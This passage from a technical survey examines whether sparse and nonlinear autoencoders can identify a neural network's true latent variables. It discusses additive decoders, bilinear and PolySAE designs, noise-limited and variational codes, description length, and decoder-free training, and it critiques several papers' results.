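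The data must also be sufficiently nonlinear. For one variable per latent, this means that the first derivatives f_i′ and second derivatives f_i″ of all the true functions are linearly independent vectors at every point. By Theorem 1, each latent then depends on only one variable near any given point, and each variable on only one latent. Theorem 2 extends this to the whole dataset if the variables' possible values form one connected region and each f_i, true or learned, gives different vectors for different inputs. Each latent is then an invertible function of one variable. The theorems also cover decoders in which each f takes a block of latents, but in that case they guarantee recovery only of the blocks, and latents within a block can still mix.

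The central step of the proof is short. Let w be the learned latents, and let v be the function that turns them into the true variables, so z_i = v_i(w). Differentiate the learned decoder first with respect to w₁ and then with respect to w₂. The result is zero, because no term contains both latents. The true decoder produces the same activations, so its result must also be zero:

Σ_i [f_i″(z_i) · ∂v_i/∂w₁ · ∂v_i/∂w₂ + f_i′(z_i) · ∂²v_i/∂w₁∂w₂] = 0

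Since the vectors f_i′ and f_i″ are linearly independent, every coefficient in this sum must be zero. For each variable, then, ∂v_i/∂w₁ · ∂v_i/∂w₂ = 0, so z_i cannot vary with both latents at the same point. The same argument applies to any other pair of latents.

This guarantee depends on curvature. If a feature lies along a straight direction, its second derivative is zero and the argument fails. For a fully linear network, any invertible mixture of the variables gives another additive decoder with perfect reconstruction. The theorem also fits language models poorly because linear independence requires at least two dimensions per variable, which rules out superposition, and because features that are usually zero don't fill a region of space. An additive autoencoder for a language model would therefore still need sparsity to separate its linear features, and the theorem does not cover that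 combination.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theory on artificial images of two balls. When the balls moved only vertically, an additive decoder's latents matched the true heights with a score of 91.5 out of 100, compared with 70.6 for an unrestricted decoder, averaged over ten runs. When the balls could also move sideways and each had a block of two latents, the additive decoder scored 92.2 and the unrestricted one 53.9. Both kinds of decoder reconstructed the images with very little error, so reconstruction error didn't show that the unrestricted decoder had mixed the two balls together in its latents.

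The first set of training images never showed both balls in the upper half. The additive decoder could still generate such images because it had learned to draw each ball separately, at every height. This matters for interventions, since editing one latent often creates a combination missing from the training data. But the new combination must also be additive. If one ball hides another, the image is no longer the sum of two separate images. Lachapelle and colleagues excluded such cases from the experiments in which the balls could move sideways.

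### The worked codes under additivity

Additivity excludes the rescaled code. Its decoder multiplies the first latent by one plus the second, so the codes (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) put 0, 1, 0 and 2 along the first feature's direction. In an additive decoder, the first and last amounts must have the same sum as the middle two, but here the sums are 2 and 1. Additivity also excludes the twist from the section on identifiability. The twist leaves codes near the edges of the square unchanged, so each latent affects only its own variable there. In an additive decoder, the same would have to hold in the middle of the square, but with the twist it does not.

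Additivity alone does not exclude the digit-interleaved code. The code uses only one latent, so its decoder is a sum with a single term, f₁(z₁), and f₁ can be any function. Lachapelle and colleagues exclude it by also requiring smooth functions and as many latents as variables.

A limit on the slope of each f_i would help. With two digits for each variable, raising the latent from 0.0999 to 0.1000 drops b from 0.99 to 0, a slope of about 9,900. The latent's range must also be fixed, or the encoder could stretch the latent to reduce the slope. With a range from 0 to 1, the slope limit also caps the length of the curve f_i can trace, so any limit well below the earlier figure of 50 rules out packing two variables into one latent to within 0.01.

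Rough packing is harder to exclude. If the back-and-forth path from the earlier example has only two rows, at b = 0.25 and b = 0.75, it has a length of 2.5 and still explains 87.5% of the variance. A circle with a diameter of 1 has a circumference of about 3.14, so any length limit that lets one latent trace this circle also lets it roughly pack two variables. We would have to rule out the packed version another way, such as by requiring a lower reconstruction error.

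### Latents that are quadratic in the activation

Another approach restricts the encoder and decoder to the simplest nonlinear operation, multiplying two numbers. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, start from an ordinary latent, which is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, and replace it with the product of two such sums. If l and r are the two vectors of weights, the product is

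(l · x)(r · x) = xᵀ l rᵀ x

In the later version, Dooms and colleagues let each latent add up several of these products with weights c_ij:

z_i = Σ_j c_ij (l_j · x)(r_j · x) = xᵀ W_i x, where W_i = Σ_j c_ij l_j r_jᵀ

Written out for two dimensions, with W_i symmetric and entries p, q and s, the latent is p x₁² + 2q x₁x₂ + s x₂². It is quadratic in x but linear in the products x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². These products are the entries of the matrix xxᵀ, so an autoencoder that takes xxᵀ as its input and target is linear. Its decoder uses the same matrices as its encoder and reconstructs

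X̂ = Σ_i z_i W_i

to match xxᵀ rather than x.

For an activation with 1,024 dimensions, xxᵀ has about a million entries, but training never has to write them out. Expanding the squared error gives

‖xxᵀ − X̂‖² = ‖x‖⁴ − 2‖z‖² + zᵀ K z

where K_ij is the sum of the products of matching entries in W_i and W_j. Everything on the right can be computed from x, the code and the weights.

As an earlier section mentioned, the sparsity penalty ignores a latent's scale. For one latent, let u be the list of its values on n tokens, usually after subtracting a learned offset. The penalty is

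(‖u‖₁/‖u‖₂ − 1)/(√n − 1)

where ‖u‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. For the values (1, 0, 0, 0) it is 0, and for (1, 1, 1, 1) it is 1. The penalty makes each latent selective across tokens, but it does not limit how many latents are active on one token, as TopK does.

### Atoms, composites and the circle

Dooms and colleagues compare three levels of restriction on the matrices W_i. An *atomic* latent has a matrix of the form wwᵀ, so its value is (w · x)². A *composite* latent is a weighted sum of a few such matrices from a shared pool. In their experiments, 8,192 latents share a pool of 16,384 matrices, and only 0.1% of the possible weights are nonzero, about 16 per latent. A *quadratic* latent can combine the whole pool.

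On a circle of radius one in the plane of the first two coordinates, an atomic latent with w = (1, 0) has the value cos²θ, so it responds to two opposite stretches of the circle. A composite latent can add x₁² and x₂², which gives 1 everywhere on the circle, so it detects that the activation contains a day, whichever day it is. Dooms and colleagues therefore say that a circle needs one composite latent of rank two, where the rank of W_i is the number of dimensions the latent depends on. An ordinary autoencoder needs at least two latents for the same plane.

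However, this latent has the same value for every day, so the day cannot be recovered from it. Reconstructing xxᵀ takes two more latents. Up to a constant factor, one equals x₁² − x₂² = cos 2θ and the other equals 2x₁x₂ = sin 2θ. The code for the circle therefore has three latents, one more than in SASA. The ring-like pictures in both studies come from projecting the activations onto the dimensions that a latent reads. They show that the latent's matrix identifies the right subspace, although its value does not give the position within it.

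The latents cos 2θ and sin 2θ also have the same values at opposite points of the circle, because xxᵀ is the same for x and −x. If a model arranged the months evenly on a circle around zero and the activation contained nothing else, January and July would be indistinguishable. Less is lost in practice, because only the sign of the whole activation disappears. If the activation also has a constant part, its products with x₁ and x₂ reveal the signs of both. A circle not centred at zero also avoids the problem, and Dooms and Gauderis found one for the first digits of years. Dooms and colleagues consider the symmetry useful when a network stores two opposite features along one direction, since one latent can then cover both.

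A more serious problem is that the target contains products the network may not have computed. Suppose that a layer stores only P and Q from the equality task, each as 1 or −1, so x = (P, Q). The diagonal entries of xxᵀ are always 1, and both off-diagonal entries are P × Q, the answer to the task, which the network computes only in a later layer. A latent for P × Q would improve the reconstruction, but P and Q could not be recovered from xxᵀ unless the activation had a constant part. A quadratic latent can therefore compute something the network has not, like the nonlinear probe in the Othello example.

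### Can a bilinear autoencoder copy its input?

An ordinary autoencoder with more latents than dimensions can copy its input if nothing enforces sparsity. Dooms and colleagues say that theirs cannot degenerate into such an "identity-like" map, and counting supports this for the sizes they use. A symmetric matrix with 1,024 rows has 524,800 distinct entries, and 8,192 latents can preserve at most 8,192 independent combinations of them, or 1.6%, so the autoencoder has to leave something out even without a sparsity penalty.

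The protection weakens if the activations vary along only a few directions. Copying all the products of m dimensions takes m(m + 1)/2 latents, so 8,192 latents are enough for 127 dimensions.

Even where copying is impossible, reconstruction does not determine the individual latents. If the matrices W_i are unrestricted, the best reconstruction uses the combinations of products that vary most, as in principal component analysis. This fixes only the space that these combinations span, since applying the same rotation to the code and the matrices leaves X̂ unchanged. The choice of rotation then depends on the sparsity penalty. Atomic latents leave less freedom, because a rotation usually turns matrices of the form wwᵀ into matrices without this form.

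This design rules out both codes from the worked examples, because a quadratic encoder can't compute z₁/(1 + z₂) or alternating digits. A latent can still mix variables, though, for example as z₁z₂ or (z₁ + z₂)².

### Results on Qwen 3.5

Dooms and colleagues trained bilinear autoencoders on the even-numbered layers of Qwen 3.5 (0.8B), a small language model, using about 8 million tokens for each. In every layer they tested, the error fell from atomic to composite to quadratic latents, as expected, because each kind of latent includes the previous one as a special case. Composite latents clearly improved on atomic ones, so combining a few directions captures structure that single directions miss. The further improvement from quadratic latents suggests that a few directions are not always enough.

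They also compared the bilinear autoencoders with an ordinary TopK autoencoder that had 32 active latents. An error in x becomes roughly twice as large in xxᵀ, so they converted the ordinary autoencoder's error before comparing. The bilinear autoencoders did better in most layers, but they were not limited to 32 active latents, so the comparison does not hold sparsity fixed. Results on Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B followed the same pattern. Reconstruction was much worse for Llama, whose activations have twice as many dimensions and therefore about four times as many pairwise products, with the same number of latents.

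In layer 18 of Qwen, five dimensions captured most composite latents well, whereas most quadratic latents spread over nearly all the available dimensions. Low-dimensional latents therefore appeared only when the design required them. Dooms and colleagues describe one composite latent that takes opposite signs for "in" before a time and "in" before a place. Another places mentions of "drug" between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. They chose these examples by hand, and about 10% of the latents were active too often to be informative.

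Dooms and colleagues also prove that, at the same threshold, an atomic latent responds to far fewer random inputs than an ordinary one. For unit vectors in 1,024 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, it responds about 10⁻⁵⁶ times as often. This result is weak evidence that quadratic latents are useful, because (w · x)² exceeds 0.5 only when w · x is above 0.71 or below −0.71. An ordinary latent with its threshold raised to 0.71 would be just as selective.

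Individual latents were unstable, agreeing by 15–50% between training runs that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. Composite latents varied especially strongly. The space spanned by all the latents agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Some of the disagreement between latents may come from the change in penalty, since these runs were not exact repeats. But the rotation argument predicts this pattern, because reconstruction fixes the space and only a much weaker criterion determines the latents within it. Dooms and colleagues conclude that researchers should care more about whether a decomposition is interpretable than whether it is true. That may be reasonable for describing activations, but it gives up on identifying a particular set of causal variables.

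Causal ablation of the latents, which they leave to future work, will be harder than with an ordinary autoencoder because the decoder produces a matrix instead of an activation. Suppose x = (1, 0) and a researcher sets the latent for x₁² − x₂² to zero, leaving the others unchanged. The reconstructed matrix then has 0.5 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. No activation has this matrix as its xxᵀ, and the activations whose xxᵀ is closest to it form a circle, so the edit does not determine what to put back into the network. Even when one direction fits best, the researcher has to choose its sign.

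### Products of latents in the decoder

In a bilinear autoencoder, the latents are quadratic in the activation. *PolySAE* does the reverse, combining an ordinary encoder with a decoder that contains products of latents. Leaving out the offset, the reconstruction is

x̂ = Az + λ₂ B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃ Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

where z ⊗ z lists all the products of two latents, and z ⊗ z ⊗ z all the products of three. A, B and Γ are matrices, and training also sets the numbers λ₂ and λ₃. If both are zero, the decoder is linear.

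To keep B and Γ small, the decoder first projects the code onto a few perpendicular directions, typically 64. It then squares and cubes the resulting numbers and maps them back to the activation. For GPT-2 small, this adds about 3% more parameters. A latent's contribution now depends on which others are active. In the main example, latents for "star" and "coffee" together produce a direction for "Starbucks" that neither produces alone.

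A decoder of this kind admits the rescaled code. Let w₁ and w₂ be the rescaled latents, and d₁ and d₂ the feature directions. The reconstruction is

w₁(1 + w₂)d₁ + w₂d₂ = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₁w₂d₁

which is an ordinary linear decoder plus one product. The limit of 64 directions does not prevent this, because w₁w₂ equals ((w₁ + w₂)² − (w₁ − w₂)²)/4, which takes only two squares. What prevents it is the encoder, which is linear apart from deciding which latents are active, so it cannot divide z₁ by 1 + z₂. If a researcher gave *PolySAE* one of the stronger encoders from the previous section, this protection would disappear.

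The tests covered four language models with up to 2 billion parameters and three ways of enforcing sparsity, always with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. One test measured how well the best single latent predicted a label, such as the topic of a news article. *PolySAE* improved the average score in all 12 combinations of model and sparsity method, by 8 points on average. The gains were smallest, at 0.7 to 4.7 points, for Gemma 2 2B, the largest model.

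Reconstruction error, however, was slightly higher than with a linear decoder in seven of the 12 combinations and lower in three. *PolySAE* can reproduce a linear decoder exactly, so its best possible error cannot be higher, and the products evidently did not help the trained model reconstruct the activations more accurately. The higher scores may come from another part of the design. On GPT-2, requiring the projection directions to be perpendicular raised the score from 75.0 to 77.9. Both versions included the products, so this comparison does not show how much the products contributed.

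The strength of an interaction was almost unrelated to how often its two latents were active together (correlation 0.06), so the decoder had not simply recorded common pairs. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the interactions on how well they matched the concept that the two latents would suggest, and it scored 12% of them above 0.9. This indicates that some products are interpretable, but it doesn't show that the language model combines its features by multiplying them.

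*PolySAE* also presents a steering experiment as causal evidence for the interactions, but the experiment didn't test them. For 27 combined concepts, it added the linear directions of two latents to GPT-2's activations, without the product term. With the latents for "Canada" and "oil", the model completed a prompt about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL", whereas the matching directions from an ordinary autoencoder produced "Trans Mountain". The target word moved up the model's ranking in 71% of 324 cases, and *PolySAE* did better than the ordinary autoencoder for 21 of the 27 concepts. These results support only the linear part of the decoder.

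## Limits on how much the code can carry

The designs in the previous two sections restrict the encoder, the decoder or both. Another option is to restrict the code instead. L0 counts the active latents but doesn't measure how much information each one holds, so the digit-interleaved code can put two variables into one latent without any added penalty. If a latent could take only a few distinguishable values, it would have no room for a second variable.

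### Noise and range

Noise can set such a limit. Suppose that training adds Gaussian noise with variance σ² to a latent before it reaches the decoder, and that the latent's own values have variance P. The information that gets through is the entropy of the noisy latent minus the entropy of the noise. Among distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so the latent carries at most

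½ log₂(2πe(P + σ²)) − ½ log₂(2πeσ²) = ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²)

bits. For P = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is about 3.3 bits, or ten distinguishable values. A digit-interleaved latent with two digits for each variable needs 13.3 bits. Even one digit for each variable needs 6.6 bits, twice the limit.

Noise limits how much the latent can carry only if training also bounds the latent's range, for example by penalising its square. Otherwise the encoder can multiply the latent by 10, which raises P to 100 and the limit to 6.6 bits, so the second digit fits again.

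Noise limits how much information each latent's value can carry, so an autoencoder can't memorise its training activations by numbering them and storing the number in a single latent. It could still store the number across several latents. Numbering the 8 billion activations in Bricken and colleagues' training set takes only 33 bits, which could be spread over ten latents of 3.3 bits each. The autoencoder could also store the number in the choice of which latents are active, since there are about 2³³⁰ ways to choose 32 active latents out of 16,384, enough to encode 330 bits.

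### The price of information in a variational autoencoder

For each latent, the encoder of a variational autoencoder produces a mean μ and a noise level σ. The decoder receives μ + σε, where ε is a standard Gaussian random number. The loss adds

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

to the reconstruction error. This penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the latent's distribution for one input is from a standard Gaussian. The μ² term limits the range, and −ln σ² grows as the noise shrinks. The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the latent is pure noise. If μ² averages 1 and σ is 0.1, the penalty averages about 2.3 in natural-log units, or 3.3 bits, which matches the capacity above.

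Because the encoder sets σ, this penalizes information without capping it. Reducing σ to 0.01 doubles both the capacity and the penalty. Packing two variables into one latent then incurs about the same penalty as giving each its own latent, so packing no longer has an advantage. Only a minimum noise level or a limit on steepness would rule it out.

*Hidden Talents of the Variational Autoencoder* (2017) analyses a simpler case, in which the mean of the decoder's output is a linear function of the code plus an offset. With the penalty, the best solution splits the data into a low-dimensional part and a sparse set of outliers, minimising a weighted count of the dimensions and the outlying entries. But mixing the coordinates of a subspace does not change its number of dimensions, so this count cannot identify the right coordinates.

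### Switching off the noise

An ordinary variational autoencoder is also poorly suited to sparse codes. An inactive latent is full of noise, so a linear decoder has to give it a weight of zero. The weights are the same for every input, so the latent becomes useless for all of them. When Lu and colleagues trained one on three four-dimensional subspaces, it used 13 latents for inputs from each subspace, about as many as the 12 dimensions of all three combined.

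Their remedy, VAEase, multiplies each latent by one minus its noise level before decoding:

z̃ = (1 − σ)z

The decoder receives almost zero when σ is close to 1 and the nearly unchanged latent when σ is close to 0. A latent can therefore be active on one input and inactive on another. Giving the decoder σ as a separate input would not work, because the encoder could store the activation in the noise levels. The reconstruction error could then become negligible while the KL penalty stayed bounded.

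The guarantee applies to data on several manifolds with dimensions r₁, r₂ and so on. It requires at least as many latents as the sum of these dimensions, and an encoder and decoder of limited steepness. Let γ be the model's assumed error variance for reconstructions, which training can push towards zero. In that limit, the best solution reconstructs the data perfectly and uses exactly r_i active latents on almost all of manifold i. In the proof, each active latent has a noise variance of about γ, so it adds ½ ln(1/γ) to the loss. Using more than r_i latents therefore increases the loss without improving the reconstruction, while using fewer leaves an error that does not shrink fast enough as γ approaches zero.

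The theorem fixes the number of active latents but not their meanings, so it does not exclude the rescaled code.

VAEase may be easier to train than a deterministic autoencoder. In the simplified model where an ordinary sparsity penalty can produce 2^d local minima, Lu and colleagues prove that their loss has only one minimum, apart from changes of sign. On the four curved manifolds from the earlier experiment, with true dimensions 5, 5, 10 and 10, VAEase used 5, 5, 11 and 11 latents. Lu and colleagues also generated images of handwritten digits from 16 random numbers each. The VAEase estimate of these images' dimension was 14.9, while two estimates based on diffusion models were 106 and 170.

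They then trained on about 2.1 million activations from a Pythia language model:

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| TopK | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary variational | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase had the lowest error and the fewest active latents, so it compressed the activations well. However, every model in this comparison had a linear decoder, a one-layer encoder, and only 300 latents for 512-dimensional activations, which is too few to separate features in superposition. Lu and colleagues also did not examine what the latents represented, so the experiment cannot show whether a noise penalty makes a nonlinear decoder safe.

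### Noise before selection

Adding noise to a standard TopK autoencoder works badly. Baker and Li (2025) tested the combination in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, using a one-layer language model and 2,048 latents with 256 active at a time. Baker and Li point out that public implementations fix σ at 1 and never sample the noise. The KL term is then ½‖μ‖², a squared penalty, and nothing limits the information in a latent. A squared penalty can encourage duplicates, since the penalty halves when two latents with the same direction split a value equally.

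Turning sampling on and letting the encoder learn σ reduced the explained variance from 90% to about 35%, even without the KL penalty. The noise came before the TopK step, so it changed which latents were active. In a trained TopK autoencoder, the median gap between the last latent kept and the first one dropped was 0.0001, but the smallest noise level the design allowed was 0.05. In one trained model, two passes over the same token selected almost unrelated sets of latents, with an overlap of 0.11 compared with 0.07 by chance. Starting from the smallest noise level raised the explained variance to 75%, still well below the model without noise.

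Baker and Li suggest using methods designed for noisy discrete choices, or separating the decision to activate a latent from its value. VAEase avoids this failure because it has no hard selection step, but Baker and Li did not test it.

### Description length

Instead of adding noise, we can count the bits in a code. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an autoencoder as a way to send activations to another person. The sender transmits the decoder once and then a code for each activation. Among autoencoders with the same reconstruction error, they prefer the one with the shortest total message. For a dictionary of D latents, with L0 active and B bits for each value, the code takes at most about

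L0(B + log₂ D)

bits, where log₂ D is the cost of saying which latent is active.

A published autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, with 65 active on average. At 7 bits per value, each code takes 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 coordinates of the activation. This comparison overstates the autoencoder's advantage because the autoencoder explains only 93% of the variance.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that L0 is 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, but they multiplied B by log₂ D where their formula adds them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits. That is still more than the ordinary autoencoder's 1,405 bits, but the gap is much smaller.

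They used description length to choose a dictionary size for MNIST images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders with different widths and values of L0 but the same error on test images, and rounded the latents to about 5 bits each. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, while very wide ones with few active latents learned shapes close to whole digits. The dictionary that gave the shortest descriptions was in between, and its latents looked like pen strokes. Choosing the lowest L0 would have favoured the near-whole digits instead. The result is encouraging, but the dataset is simple, and they judged by eye that strokes are the right parts.

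Minimising description length can also avoid a bad solution that minimising L0 would produce. In the earlier collection of German texts, half of them about law, L0 was lower with one latent for German legal texts and another for other German texts than with separate latents for "German" and "law". If we encode each latent separately as on or off, the first pair takes two bits per text. The second pair takes one, because the "German" latent is always on and needs no bits.

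Limiting how much the code can carry does much less against feature absorption. Suppose that 10% of tokens start with S and 1% of those are the word "short". If each latent is encoded separately, the correct code takes 0.4804 bits per token and the absorbed code takes 0.4772, so the limit favors absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose encoding a specific feature only when its general feature is active. This lowers the correct code to 0.4771 bits, but such a small advantage could easily disappear in training.

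*Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* proposes using description length to choose between explanations that use the same dictionary and have equal L0 and reconstruction error. Description length can also be used to compare designs. A group of latents, as in the SASA design from the previous section, needs only one label, so two values from one group take fewer bits than two latents chosen separately. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compared such groups with ordinary sparse autoencoders on activations from the image model DINOv3. At the same distortion, the groups gave shorter descriptions, and groups of two to four latents gave the shortest.

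### Including the decoder

The decoder's description length stays the same as the dataset grows, so Ayonrinde and colleagues concentrate on the codes. This is reasonable for a linear decoder. Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary had 131,072 directions of 512 numbers each. At 7 bits per number, describing the dictionary adds only 0.06 bits for each of the 8 billion activations.

Memorisation would look like excellent compression if the length of a nonlinear decoder were not counted. A lookup table needs only a 33-bit number to identify each of these activations. But the table must also store the activation's 512 numbers, which take 3,584 bits at the same precision. Counting both gives 3,617 bits per activation, slightly more than sending the activation directly.

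Some losses already include part of this count. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for each dictionary direction, equal to the largest coefficient the direction receives on any input. The penalty is zero only if no input uses the direction. For a nonlinear decoder, the count would have to cover all the weights, including those that combine latents.

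Even a complete count of bits may favour a code that reveals nothing about the network's variables. For instance, the code could be the text that produced the activation, and the decoder could be a copy of GPT-2. Each token takes at most 15.6 bits, so in passages of 128 tokens, the text up to an average position takes about 1,000 bits. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters of 32 bits each, which add about half a bit per activation when spread over 8 billion activations. This scheme reconstructs every activation exactly and takes fewer bits than the published autoencoder. Quotations in natural language autoencoders cause the same problem.

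Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call independent additivity. The explanation of a whole code must be roughly the sum of the explanations of its latents, so that we can understand each latent without knowing the values of the others. This excludes the copied network and the rescaled code by restricting the decoder, as in the previous two sections, rather than by counting bits.

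### What the rescaled code costs

The rescaled code has the same L0 and dictionary size as the original. Its decoder needs only one extra multiplication, which adds almost nothing to the message when we spread it over a large dataset. We still need to determine whether its latents require greater precision.

Let w₁ = z₁/(1 + z₂) be the first rescaled latent. An error in w₁ grows by a factor of 1 + z₂ in the decoder, so w₁ needs finer precision. But its values also cover a range that is smaller by the same factor, and the two effects cancel. The second latent does need extra precision, because an error in it now affects both variables. For the same contribution to the reconstruction error, and when the noise is small, this costs an extra

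½ log₂(1 + w₁²)

bits. At (2, 3), w₁ is 0.5 and the cost is 0.16 bits. If both variables are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 3, the average cost is about 0.3 bits.

A variational autoencoder can adjust its noise for each input, so roughly this penalty applies to it. Its KL term also favours latents that are independent across the dataset. As the section on identifiability showed, this can favour or disfavour the rescaled code, depending on whether the causal variables are independent.

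Fixed noise separates the two codes somewhat more clearly. With σ = 0.1 and the same average squared value for each latent, the unexplained variance in this example rises from about 1.3% with the original code to 2.3% with the mixed one. This difference is small compared with the errors that researchers accept in autoencoders for language models. More generally, a code that mixes variables without losing anything still carries the same information about them. Limits on information can penalize lookup tables and dense packing, but they are a weak way to choose between two smooth codes with the same number of latents.

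### Training without a decoder

All these methods limit or penalise the information in the code. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) instead removes the decoder and requires every latent to carry some information. There is no reconstruction error, so a decoder cannot compensate for badly organised latents.

Each latent d_j = ReLU(w_j · x + b_j) measures a distance from a prototype, with zero meaning a close match. The main loss is

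−log Σ_j exp(−d_j)

which is low when at least one prototype matches the input. Its slope with respect to d_j is exp(−d_j) divided by the sum of these terms over all latents. In a mixture model, which describes data as coming from several overlapping clusters, this fraction is the responsibility of cluster j for the input. Gradient descent therefore resembles expectation–maximisation, the standard algorithm that alternates between assigning data to clusters and adjusting the clusters.

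On its own, this loss has a trivial solution in which every distance is zero for every input and the latents carry no information. The corresponding solution in a mixture of Gaussian clusters is to make each cluster infinitely wide, so that it matches everything. The log-determinant of each cluster's covariance matrix prevents this by penalizing wide clusters. Oursland describes this term as stopping clusters from shrinking to a point, but it actually favors narrow clusters.

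The replacement has two parts:

−Σ_j log Var(d_j) + ‖Corr(d) − I‖²

The variance part becomes infinite if a latent is constant. In the decorrelation part, Corr(d) is the correlation matrix of the latents and I is the identity matrix, so this part is zero when no two latents are correlated. This choice is based on the log-determinant of a covariance matrix, which also splits into log variances and a part that depends on correlations.

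Oursland tested the losses on MNIST with 64 latents. Redundancy in the table is the value of ‖Corr(d) − I‖² after training.

| Loss | Constant latents | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Main loss only | 64 | – |
| Main loss and variance | 0 | 1,875 |
| Main loss, variance and decorrelation | 0 | 29 |
| Variance and decorrelation only | 0 | 28 |

The variance part prevents collapse, and the decorrelation part prevents the latents from duplicating one another. Both work without the main loss, which mostly softened the competition between latents. With the full loss, the latents resembled whole digits. A linear classifier identified the digit from them with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% from a standard sparse autoencoder's latents and about 92% from raw pixels. The standard autoencoder was a weak baseline, since half of its 64 latents were active on an average image and Oursland had not tuned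 it.

The full loss doesn't limit the range of the latents. Multiplying all weights and offsets by a large number increases every variance without changing the correlations, so the loss can fall without bound as long as each input has some latent at zero. This probably accounts for a result that Oursland leaves unexplained. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, reached a loss of −1,420 where plain gradient descent reached −967, but the classifier was no more accurate. The main loss can't account for most of that difference, so the variances must have grown.

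The one-layer encoder in these tests cannot compute either example code. With a deeper encoder, the loss would not prevent packing, because a latent that holds alternating digits can have a large variance and little correlation with other latents. Whether the loss favours the rescaled code depends on the data. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 3, the rescaled latents have a correlation of −0.52, so decorrelation favours the original. In the earlier example with z₁ = (1 + z₂)w, only the rescaled latents are uncorrelated, so training would favour the wrong code. Oursland did not test the method on language model activations, where correlated features could cause this error.
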